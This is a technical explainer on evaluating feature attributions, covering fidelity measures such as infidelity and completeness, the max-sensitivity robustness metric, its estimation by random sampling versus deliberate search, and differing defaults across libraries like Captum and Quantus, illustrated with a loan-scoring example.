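# Max-sensitivity and the conflict between robust and faithful explanations

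## What is a feature attribution, and how is its fidelity measured?

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Explainable AI is research that tries to describe what such models do. One of its most common products is the feature attribution, a list with one number per input feature, indicating how much that feature mattered to a particular output. A method that produces such a list is called an explainer. Dozens of explainers exist, and two of them often give conflicting attributions for the same output.

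Researchers judge attributions by several properties, including fidelity and robustness. Fidelity is how accurately an attribution describes what the model does. Robustness is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity measures robustness, and a good score does not guarantee fidelity. Many papers use "faithfulness" for fidelity and "stability" for robustness. Subhash, Chen and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) and found that a property called robustness in one paper may be called fidelity in another.

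Credit scoring is an everyday example. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example of such a rejection. A short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit already in use) together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it without the other. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

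To turn this into a formula, give each of the four features a scale that runs from 0, its value for a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, to 1, its value for the applicant who was refused. One function that fits the description is

f(x) = 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ + 2.5x₄

with credit history, utilization, delinquency and inquiries in that order. The refused applicant, x = (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 9.5 and the reference applicant scores 0. In general a model is a function f that turns d input numbers into one output, and an attribution is a vector Φ(f, x) with d entries. The notation comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the paper that also introduced max-sensitivity. It makes plain that the attribution depends on the input as well as the model, so a second applicant may get a different list from the same lender.

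### Six explainers

The gradient is the simplest explainer. It assigns to each feature the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For the refused applicant, the gradient is (4, 4, 3, 2.5). The entry for credit history is 4 because the derivative with respect to that feature is 4x₂ and x₂ is 1.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. The averaging is meant to smooth out gradients that jump between nearby inputs. For the loan formula, which has no such jumps, the average equals the original gradient.

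Occlusion resets one feature, or one patch of an image, to a reference value and records how far the output falls. Resetting either credit history or utilization removes the whole joint penalty, so occlusion gives each an attribution of 4.

LIME draws many altered versions of the input, weights them by their closeness to the original and fits a linear model to the outputs, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of terms small. The coefficients are the attribution. On the loan formula, if there is no penalty and each feature reset shrinks a sample's weight by the same factor, the first two coefficients lie between 2 and 4. They move closer to 4 as the weights concentrate on the applicant.

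Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. The gradient for credit history is 0 at the start of the line, where utilization is 0, and 4 at the end; its average along the line is 2.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features to the reference input one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with its average contribution. Credit history contributes 4 when it is added after utilization and 0 when it is added before, so its average contribution is 2. The exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, so software for most kinds of model, except tree models, uses a sample.

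| Explainer | Credit history | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| SHAP | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The methods in the table use different units. The gradient and SmoothGrad give rates, output per unit of input, while occlusion, integrated gradients and SHAP give amounts that already account for how much the feature changes. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds directly. The comparison is valid in the loan example only because every feature changes by exactly 1.

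### Completeness

The last column of the table bears on a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus a fixed reference output,

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where x′ is the reference input. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet this condition on the loan formula, since their entries sum to 9.5. The gradient and occlusion count the joint penalty twice and overshoot by 4. For integrated gradients the result holds on any differentiable model, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise between its two ends. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explainers, list completeness as a general property of integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, and as a conditional one for LIME.

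Completeness is a weak test of fidelity. It puts only one equation on d numbers, so the list (9.5, 0, 0, 0), which attributes the refusal entirely to credit history, satisfies it as well as the SHAP values do. It also doesn't specify the reference input. For the model f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients from two references. The result is (½, ½) starting from (0, 0), and (0, 1) starting from (1, 0), where only the second feature changes. Both lists are complete and free of errors, but a reader who doesn't know the reference cannot interpret either one.

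### Gradient error and infidelity

A stricter measure compares the whole vector with something computed from the model. Gradient error is the distance between the attribution and the model's gradient at the same input:

‖Φ(f, x) − ∇f(x)‖

A lower value means higher fidelity. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) use the square of this distance, summed over inputs, as their main definition of faithfulness. They point out that many published measures reduce to it in some settings, such as when the input changes are Gaussian noise and similarity is measured by Euclidean distance.

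One can reasonably argue for taking the gradient as the standard. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) separates two requirements for an attribution. The first is that the sign of a score should be correct, so a feature with a positive score should push the output up. The gradient gives the strongest possible guarantees about sign, and any explainer with similar guarantees must agree with it qualitatively. The second is that the size of a score should reflect the feature's impact on the output. The paper concedes that this requirement is somewhat ambiguous, because impact can mean several things.

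A one-feature model from Sarpong and Commey shows how much that ambiguity matters. Let f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a curve that rises steeply and then flattens out, and take the input x = 1 with reference 0. The output is 0.993 above the reference output, and the only feature is responsible for all of that difference. The gradient at x = 1 is 0.034. Its gradient error is zero by definition, while integrated gradients and occlusion, which both give 0.993, have a gradient error of 0.96. Yet someone who wants to know why the output is high learns more from 0.993, because the gradient is accurate only for very small changes in x.

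Infidelity makes the size and kind of change an explicit part of the measure. Choose a probability distribution over input changes, draw a change I from it, and subtract it from the input. The output actually falls by f(x) − f(x − I). The attribution, read as a set of rates, predicts a fall of IᵀΦ(f, x), which is each feature's change times its attribution, summed over the features. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the two:

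E[(IᵀΦ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Again, lower infidelity means a more faithful attribution. On the flattening curve, a perturbation of I = 1 resets the input to the reference, and the output falls by 0.993. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.034, so its infidelity is about 0.92, while the attribution 0.993 has an infidelity of zero. With I = 0.01, the gradient is more faithful. The output falls by 0.000345 and the gradient predicts 0.000337, while the attribution 0.993 predicts a fall almost thirty times the true one.

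The choice of the perturbation I also matters when features interact, as the loan formula shows. Suppose I resets one feature at a time, each with equal probability. The gradient predicts all four falls in the output exactly, so its infidelity is 0. SHAP is exact for two features but predicts a fall of 2 instead of 4 for each of the other two, so its infidelity is 2. If I instead resets all four features at once, the output falls by 9.5. SHAP predicts this exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the gradient predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

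Yeh and colleagues work this out in general. When the changes vary in enough directions, exactly one attribution has the lowest possible infidelity:

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is ordinary least squares. It fits the best linear rule for predicting the change in output from the change in input, with no constant term. Several familiar explainers turn out to be special cases:

- If I changes a single feature by an amount ε, and ε shrinks towards zero, the best attribution approaches the gradient. Infidelity and gradient error then coincide up to a constant: with each of d features equally likely, infidelity is close to ε²/d times the squared gradient error.
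- If I sets a single feature to zero, the best attribution, multiplied by the input, is occlusion.
- If I sets random groups of features to zero, with the weights that SHAP uses, the best attribution times the input is the Shapley value.
- If I is always the same step from the input to one fixed reference, there is no unique winner. Every attribution whose products with the step satisfy completeness has an infidelity of zero.

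Subhash and colleagues add LIME to the family, but LIME strictly belongs only if it has no penalty, its linear fit passes through the input, and its weighted samples match the distribution of I.

When infidelity is used to claim that one explainer is more faithful than another, the claim depends partly on which changes to the input are counted. The experiments by Yeh and colleagues support this. They argued that deleting scattered pixels from an image removes little information, since the neighbouring pixels remain, so they defined I as the removal of square patches instead. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, infidelity averaged over 50 images was 2.38 for the gradient times the image, 1.88 for integrated gradients, 1.20 for SHAP and 0.46 for the attribution fitted to square patches. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the scores were 15.99, 16.03, 5.78 and 2.27 respectively.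 The fitted attribution was bound to score lowest, because it was chosen to minimise infidelity for square patches. When Yeh and colleagues drew I from SHAP's own distribution, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

Before computing infidelity, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by the constant that would give it the best score, so that explainers on different scales could be compared fairly. The published scores therefore ignore errors in an attribution's overall size. For example, the gradient of the loan formula, multiplied by 9.5/13.5, would get a perfect score on the test that resets all the inputs at once.

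### Does low infidelity help people?

Yeh and colleagues also ran a small test with people, using two models for which they knew, at least approximately, which part of the input the model relied on. Each input had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption naming an animal in the other. The first model was trained on pictures that always matched their captions, and it learned to rely on the picture. It was right 90 percent of the time with only the picture and 50 percent with only the caption. For the second model, the researchers replaced 60 percent of the training pictures at random. It learned to rely on the caption, and was right 98 percent of the time with only the caption and 50 percent with only the picture.

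Sixteen users then saw inputs whose picture and caption agreed, along with the model's prediction and one attribution, and had to say whether the model relied on the picture or the caption. Each user did this for both models and four explainers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Explainer | Infidelity | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
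| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Attribution of least infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and the researchers take this as support for the measure in this setting, but the support is narrower than the table suggests. With sixteen users and two models, there are 32 answers per explainer, so the first three accuracies correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers. These scores could have come from guessing, and differences of one answer don't show whether a moderately lower infidelity helps anyone.

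The test's design accounts for much of the gap between 17 and 28 correct answers. The perturbation, I, removed either the left or the right half of the image, so the winning attribution was fitted to the effect of removing each half, which is very nearly what the users were asked about. The result does support the claim that an attribution with low infidelity can give people the information they want if the changes in I match that information, but in most applications nobody knows beforehand that the answer lies in one of two halves.

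### Why no single measure has won

Infidelity is one of many measures of fidelity, and the others can give different results. Shanklin and colleagues compare it with two measures that look only at the features an attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when all other features are removed, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the top features themselves are removed, so a large fall is good. Both seem like fair tests of whether an attribution has found the features that matter.

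They then construct one model with four features and one input, and score three attributions of the same output:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

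Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The model's score at the input is 20, and removing only the first feature lowers it by 12, so the attribution that gives that feature 12 does best on infidelity, computed here from single-feature removals. But the model scores only 1 with features 1 and 2 alone, so the same attribution ranks last on sufficiency. The model behaves reasonably, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. This constructed example proves that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular fidelity measures correlated only weakly, and an explainer that ranked first on one often ranked last on another.

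Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures define different quantities rather than estimating a shared one more or less well, so they reject the search for the accurate measure. They base this on rewriting eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response by the model, and how to combine the results. The rewritten versions rank attributions exactly as the originals do. An attribution can be read as a forecast of output changes, a ranking, or a selection of the features that sufficed. The right reading depends on how the attribution will be used, and whoever picks a measure should justify it by that use.

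Such a justification can be hard to give, as the refused loan shows. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by Shapley value. If the notice to the applicant had room for two reasons, it would list delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5), because credit history and utilization get only 2 each. Yet correcting either credit history or utilization would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either feature in the notice. If the utilization figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. US rules do not prescribe a single method for selecting reasons, but one purpose of the notice is to help people find mistakes, which is a reason to measure fidelity by single-feature changes.

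That measure fails on a slightly different model. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies when either the credit history is short or the utilization is high, and both are true of the applicant. Resetting one feature doesn't change the model's output, because the other still triggers the penalty. An attribution that gives both features zero therefore has an infidelity of zero under single-feature changes, even though the two features together account for the whole penalty. SHAP gives each feature 2 and scores worse.

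## What does max-sensitivity measure?

Researchers took an interest in robustness after finding that they could drastically change the explanation of an image classifier's answer without changing the answer.

### Attributions that change when the prediction does not

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a model that labels a pathology image as malignant. A doctor might biopsy the region with the highest attributions. If a visually identical image, also labelled malignant, had its highest attributions somewhere else, the doctor would have good reason to worry.

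To see whether this could happen, they took 512 photographs that a neural network had classified correctly. For each one, they searched for small pixel changes that would alter the saliency map (an attribution drawn as a heat map) as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In one case, the network still labelled the image a trailer truck, but the most important region in the saliency map had moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

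Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random changes, adding 8 to each pixel or subtracting 8 from it at random, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the gradient, for integrated gradients and for DeepLIFT, an explainer that passes scores backwards through a network. The overlap figure overstates the effect, because the random changes, unlike the deliberate ones, left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

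The cause is the model's second derivatives. If the input moves by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of these derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient never changes. In a network with many thousands of inputs, tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the gradient even when the output hardly changes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore don't call the gradient wrong, since it correctly describes the network at both images and differs because the network behaves differently around each one.

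Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested LIME and SHAP, which need only the model's outputs. They wanted explanations to be robust for two reasons. First, an explanation meant to hold around an input should stay roughly constant there. Second, anyone who uses the explanation as a simple substitute for the model needs it to work for nearby inputs too.

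They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on each of several standard datasets and sampled test inputs (the paper gives the number as both 100 and 200). Around each input, they searched for the neighbour with the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input, moving no feature by more than 0.1. Each trial required rerunning the explainer, so they allowed LIME and SHAP only 40 trials per input. Small numerical changes make little sense for COMPAS, a criminal reoffending dataset with categorical features, so they compared pairs among roughly 600 real test cases instead.

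In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concluded that most explainers are not robust even when the model is. LIME and SHAP often gave very different attributions to nearly identical inputs. On MNIST digits, where the researchers could also test gradient-based explainers, small changes affected all the methods, and LIME most of all. On a photograph of a bull mastiff, a change that moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 produced a very different gradient map.

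That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A random forest's output is flat in most places and jumps at the trees' thresholds, so two close neighbours on either side of a threshold may need different explanations. LIME also draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same input can disagree. The measured ratio therefore reflects both changes in the model's output and noise in the explainer. Still, the basic finding has held up in newer work. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compared explainers on a neural network and found LIME and SHAP much less robust than DeepLIFT.

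### The definition

Yeh and colleagues kept the search for the worst neighbour but dropped the division by distance. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution itself:

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here x is the input to be explained and y is a neighbour of x. A lower score means a more robust attribution. Each score is for a single input, so grading an explainer requires averaging the scores over many inputs.

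The neighbour y can be any point within range, including one that resembles no real image or loan applicant. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses a narrower version, in which y must come from the dataset and receive the same prediction as x.

The radius r limits how far y may be from x, but its meaning depends on the distance measure. Yeh and colleagues set r to 0.1 and used the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change in any one feature, so every pixel can change by 0.1 at once. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that adds up to a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of 2.8. A Euclidean radius of 0.1 would allow far smaller changes.

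Yeh and colleagues measured the change in the attribution by Euclidean distance. They first scaled every attribution to length 1, since otherwise an explainer would get a lower score just for producing smaller numbers. The score then runs from 0, for attributions that point in the same direction, to 2, for opposite ones. On CIFAR-10, the gradient times the image averaged 1.15, a distance that corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between two attributions.

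Max-sensitivity is a worst-case measure because the score depends only on the neighbour whose explanation differs most. Average sensitivity uses the mean instead. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, includes both. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) defends the maximum because one large deviation can matter in a high-stakes setting even when the average looks acceptable. In practice, researchers estimate the maximum from a sample of neighbours.

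The model's outputs f(x) and f(y) do not appear in the formula, where f enters only through the explainer. Max-sensitivity therefore compares two attributions with each other, but not with the model.

### Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

The ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated is the local Lipschitz constant of the explainer:

L(x, r) = the largest value of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all y ≠ x with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

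For any neighbour, the attribution changes by at most L times the distance, and the distance is at most r. It follows that

SENS_MAX ≤ L · r

The two quantities agree for the loan formula from the credit example, f(x) = 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ + 2.5x₄. Its gradient is (4x₂, 4x₁, 3, 2.5). If each feature may move by up to 0.1, the first two entries can each change by up to 0.4, which gives a max-sensitivity of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57. The Lipschitz constant is 5.66, and 5.66 × 0.1 is also 0.57.

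Max-sensitivity and L behave differently when an attribution jumps. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. L divides the size of the jump by the distance between the inputs, so it grows without limit as inputs on either side of a border get closer. If no attribution is longer than B, max-sensitivity is at most 2B, because no two attributions can be further apart than that. Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity partly because a bounded quantity is easier to estimate reliably.

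Published max-sensitivity scores don't all follow the original definition. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, reports a "Max Sensitivity" that divides each change in the explanation by the size of the input change. This estimates the Lipschitz constant, so the score is not comparable with those that follow the original definition. Explanation continuity, an older measure in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), is also a ratio, but it takes the maximum over all pairs of inputs, however far apart.

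### A model with one jump

The same 2017 paper uses a very simple model to show how gradient-based explanations jump:

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

A lender might score applicants by the higher of two risk ratings. If an applicant's ratings are (1.00, 0.98), the first is higher, so a small change in it changes the score by the same amount. A small change in the second has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0). For an applicant whose second rating is higher, the gradient is (0, 1).

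If each rating can move by up to r, a neighbour has the other gradient only when its second rating is higher than its first. The gap is 0.02 and each rating can close at most r of it, so the order can flip only if r is more than 0.01. Below that radius, every neighbour has the gradient (1, 0) and max-sensitivity is 0. Above it, some neighbour has the gradient (0, 1), and max-sensitivity is the distance between the two gradients, which is √2 or about 1.41. (At exactly 0.01, the two ratings can tie at 0.99, where the gradient does not exist.) If r limited the Euclidean distance instead, the switch would come at about 0.014.

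The table gives both measures for applicants at different distances from the line x₁ = x₂, with a radius of 0.05 and the maximum norm.

| Ratings | Smallest change that reaches the line | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.80) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.00, 0.98) | 0.01 | 1.41 | 141 |
| (1.00, 0.998) | 0.001 | 1.41 | 1,414 |
| (1.00, 0.9998) | 0.0001 | 1.41 | 14,142 |

Max-sensitivity measures the size of any jump within the radius r. The Lipschitz constant also reflects how close the jump is, but it grows without limit as that distance shrinks. Neither number means much unless the user would regard a change of size r as negligible. If the lender's ratings are accurate only to within 0.05, the last three applicants could easily have received the opposite explanation. If they are accurate to within 0.005, the second applicant's explanation is stable, and a max-sensitivity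 computed at 0.05 would wrongly flag it as unstable.

Moving from (1.00, 0.98) to (0.989, 0.991) reverses the gradient but lowers the score by only 0.009. So a nearly constant prediction, like the one for the bull mastiff, doesn't prove that the model works the same way at both inputs. The gradient is correct on both sides of the line, with a gradient error of 0.

SHAP, a different explainer, avoids the jump. With (0, 0) as the reference input, it gives the applicant with ratings (1.00, 0.98) the attribution (0.51, 0.49), and its max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.05 is only about 0.08. But the two ratings get almost equal attributions even though a small change in the second would have no effect, and the gradient error is about 0.7. Tadesse and colleagues list four properties, including robustness and faithfulness, that no explainer can maximise together unless the model's gradient is the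 same everywhere.

### A perfect score for a constant

The easiest way to get a low max-sensitivity is to ignore the input. Suppose an explainer returns (9.5, 0, 0, 0) for every applicant, attributing everything to credit history. Then Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x) is zero for every neighbour, so max-sensitivity is 0 at any radius and under any norm. It is also 0 for every model, because the explainer doesn't use the model. The gradient of the loan formula has a worse max-sensitivity, 0.57, even though its gradient error is 0.

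A constant attribution is sometimes correct. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so an explainer that returns the gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0 and no gradient error. A meaningless explanation can also score 0. For this reason, *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) warns against using sensitivity as the sole measure of an explanation.

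Yeh and colleagues made the same point when they introduced the metric. The first of their two objections to minimising it was that sensitivity captures only part of what people want from an explanation, and that a constant explanation minimises it even if that explanation is nonsensical.

Their second objection is that when an explainer does describe the model, some of its sensitivity may be legitimate. The model itself may be sensitive, or the explainer may measure the model's rate of change, which can vary more than the output does. For example, if f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by 0.39 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, while the slope falls from 5 to 3.03. An explainer that reported the same slope at both points would be more robust but wrong at one or both of them. Reducing sensitivity in such a case may reduce fidelity and move the explanation towards the empty constant.

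Subhash and colleagues likewise separate the sensitivity of a model from that of its explanation. When a faithful explanation changes because the model does, they regard the loss of robustness as an inevitable trade-off. They are more interested in cases where the explanation is unstable even though the model is robust, since the model's behavior doesn't account for the instability. Max-sensitivity is the same in both cases if the attributions change by the same amount. Yeh and colleagues still think max-sensitivity is worth lowering, provided that infidelity also falls.

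## How is max-sensitivity estimated, and what changes the score?

There are infinitely many inputs within the radius r, so researchers estimate max-sensitivity by Monte Carlo sampling, which means trying some of them at random. For one input x, the procedure is:

1. Compute the attribution of x.
2. Draw a neighbour, usually by adding a separate random number between −r and r to each feature.
3. Run the explainer on the neighbour.
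4. Measure the distance between the two attributions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the largest distance.

Yeh and colleagues drew 50 neighbours per input and averaged the scores of 50 test inputs.

The procedure works with any explainer, but it can be slow. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that the amount of computation is proportional to the number of draws and to the computation needed for a single explanation. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) give the example of integrated gradients with 200 steps, which takes a million passes through the network when tested on 100 images with 50 neighbours each.

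### Random draws can miss the worst neighbour

Every sampled neighbour is one of the inputs the definition covers. The largest change in the sample is therefore at most the true maximum, provided the explainer always gives the same explanation for the same input.

The sampled estimate can fall far below the true max-sensitivity even for the two-rating model max(x₁, x₂). At the ratings (1.00, 0.98), a radius of 0.011 lets the gap between the ratings change by up to 0.022. This is just enough to close the gap of 0.02 and put the second rating ahead, which flips the gradient, so the true max-sensitivity is √2, or about 1.41. The neighbours where the gradient flips fill a small triangle in one corner of the square of possible neighbours. The triangle's short sides are 0.002 long, so its area is 0.000002, while the square's is 0.000484. The triangle covers about 0.4 percent of the square, so in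 about 81 percent of runs, 50 uniform draws all fall outside it and the estimated score is 0.

| Draws | Runs that report 0 | Average reported score (true value 1.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 0.06 |
| 50 | 81% | 0.26 |
| 200 | 44% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.39 |

Averaging over more test inputs doesn't correct the error, because none of the scores being averaged is too high. Average sensitivity, which uses the mean change, doesn't have this bias. Its true value here is 0.006, and repeated runs average out to that figure however few draws each one uses, though a single run of 50 draws will still usually give 0.

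Images make the problem worse. Suppose the gradient of an MNIST classifier jumps at a flat border, and all 784 pixels count equally towards crossing it. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction moves the input 2.8 towards the border. In a random neighbour, most of the pixel changes cancel out, so the best of 50 draws typically gets only about 0.13 closer. Random draws will almost never reach a border at a distance of 1, even though it is well inside the neighbourhood.

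### Searching for the worst neighbour

The alternative is to search deliberately for the worst neighbour. For the two ratings, testing the four corners of the square is enough, and the gradient has flipped at one of them, (0.989, 0.991). An image has far too many corners to test, so researchers move towards a bad neighbour in small steps. They work out which small pixel changes would make the attribution differ more, apply them, move back inside the radius if necessary, and repeat.

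Myana and colleagues ran such a search for 100 steps from each of three random starting points, and required the predicted class to stay the same. ReLU networks posed a difficulty, because the gradient is constant within each linear region and gives the search no slope to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the ReLU units with smooth curves during the search, then computed the final scores on the original network. For integrated gradients on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they report these scores at a radius of 0.1:

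| Network | 50 random draws | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 1.27 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 1.17 |

The search found changes 1.8 to 3.7 times as large as random draws did. It also changed the order of the networks. EVA-02 had the third-highest score under random draws but the lowest under search. The order of the explainers was more stable. Integrated gradients was the least robust of the three explainers the researchers searched, on every network and by both methods. But its scores were many times higher than the others', so even a crude estimate would have ranked it last.

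The search scores are still lower bounds, because the search can stop at a local maximum. The method also works only if the explainer's output varies smoothly with the input, so it can't be used with LIME on a random forest, for example.

*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) computes an upper bound on how far the attribution can move while the predicted label stays the same. The bound is only as reliable as the first-order Taylor approximation it uses, which extrapolates from the attribution's rate of change at x. At the ratings (1.00, 0.98) that rate is zero, so such an extrapolation would predict no change.

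The choice between sampling neighbours at random and searching for the worst one depends on the threat. Subhash and colleagues point out that the max-sensitivity formula suits an adversary, who wants the neighbour that changes the explanation most while the model's output stays the same. Random draws cannot rule out that such a neighbour exists. They are closer to ordinary measurement noise, but for noise the average change is arguably more informative than the largest of 50 draws. *FRInGe* describes its own score as a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound.

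### Library defaults

Several software libraries implement max-sensitivity. Captum provides explainers and metrics for PyTorch models, Quantus specialises in evaluating explanations, and attribench and beexai are smaller evaluation libraries. The libraries' settings differ from the original paper's and from one another's.

| Source | Draws per input | Radius | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 50 | 0.1 | Both attributions to length 1 |
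| Captum | 10 | 0.02 | Change divided by the length of the original attribution |
| Quantus | 200 | 0.2 | Off |
| attribench | User's choice | User's choice | Both attributions to a largest entry of 1 |
| beexai | 5 | 0.5 | Change divided by the length of the added noise, times 100 |

These differences can change the score even for the two ratings. With Captum's defaults, about a quarter of runs at (1.00, 0.98) would report 0, although the true value at that radius is 1.41. With 200 uniform draws and a radius of 0.2, practically every run would detect the flip.

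The Quantus documentation is inconsistent about the defaults for max-sensitivity. The function's signature, which sets the defaults, turns scaling off, but the description below it lists scaling as on by default. The description also lists Gaussian noise as the default perturbation, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it would not stay within any radius. The description for average sensitivity is the same, but the signature there specifies uniform noise.

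Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started* overrides most of these defaults. It uses 10 draws and a bound of 0.1, turns scaling on, and takes the absolute value of every attribution. With absolute values, a feature whose attribution flips from 1 to −1 counts as unchanged, even though the explanation has reversed. A "Quantus max-sensitivity" computed with the tutorial's settings is therefore not comparable to one computed with the defaults.

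The beexai code divides each input's score by the length of the noise added to the whole batch of test inputs, not just to that input. The noise for 400 loan applicants is about twice as long as the noise for 100, so scoring 400 applicants instead of 100 roughly halves the result, even with the same model and explainer.

### Scaling the attributions

Suppose an attribution changes from (1, 1) to (3, 0). The unscaled change has a length of 2.24. Scaling both attributions to length 1 first, as in Yeh and colleagues' experiments, gives a score of 0.77. Captum's rule gives 1.58, and attribench's gives 1.00.

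If both attributions have length 1, the score cannot exceed 2. Captum's rule has no upper limit, because the neighbour's attribution can be any number of times longer than the original. Captum's score also depends on which input comes first. A change from (3, 0) to (1, 1) scores 0.75, while the reverse change scores 1.58. Under attribench's rule, the limit grows with the number of features and reaches 56 for an MNIST digit.

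The search result of 2.04 on ResNet101 is above 2, the largest possible distance between two attributions of length 1. Myana and colleagues therefore cannot have scaled their attributions to that length, and this affects how the explainers compare. With random draws on that network, SmoothGrad scored 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.69, so SmoothGrad looks about five times as robust. They also report relative input stability, which divides each change by the length of the original attribution and by the relative size of the input change. SmoothGrad scored 102 on this measure and integrated gradients 30, and lower is better on both measures. Both explainers faced the same kind of random input changes, so the reversal must come mainly from differences in the length of their attributions.

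The paper's own explainer, a variant of integrated gradients, still came first, but by a smaller margin. Its max-sensitivity was 116 times lower than the next-best explainer's, and its relative input stability was 12 times lower.

Dividing by the distance between the inputs, as FRInGe does, does not change the ranking of explainers, because random neighbours of a large image all lie at nearly the same distance from it. On ResNet101, the estimated Lipschitz constant of nearly every explainer equals its max-sensitivity divided by 22.4, within rounding. That divisor grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so after the division, scores for different image sizes are no longer comparable.

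### Radius and realistic neighbours

A larger radius can raise the true maximum but never lower it, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. Published radii vary by a factor of ten. FRInGe uses 0.02 and *NoiseGrad* (2021), which explains a model by adding noise to its weights, uses 0.2, both with 10 draws. The same radius can also allow different amounts of noise in two papers, depending on how pixel values are scaled. If one researcher divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 before adding noise and another doesn't, the first researcher's radius of 0.1 is only 0.025 on the original scale.

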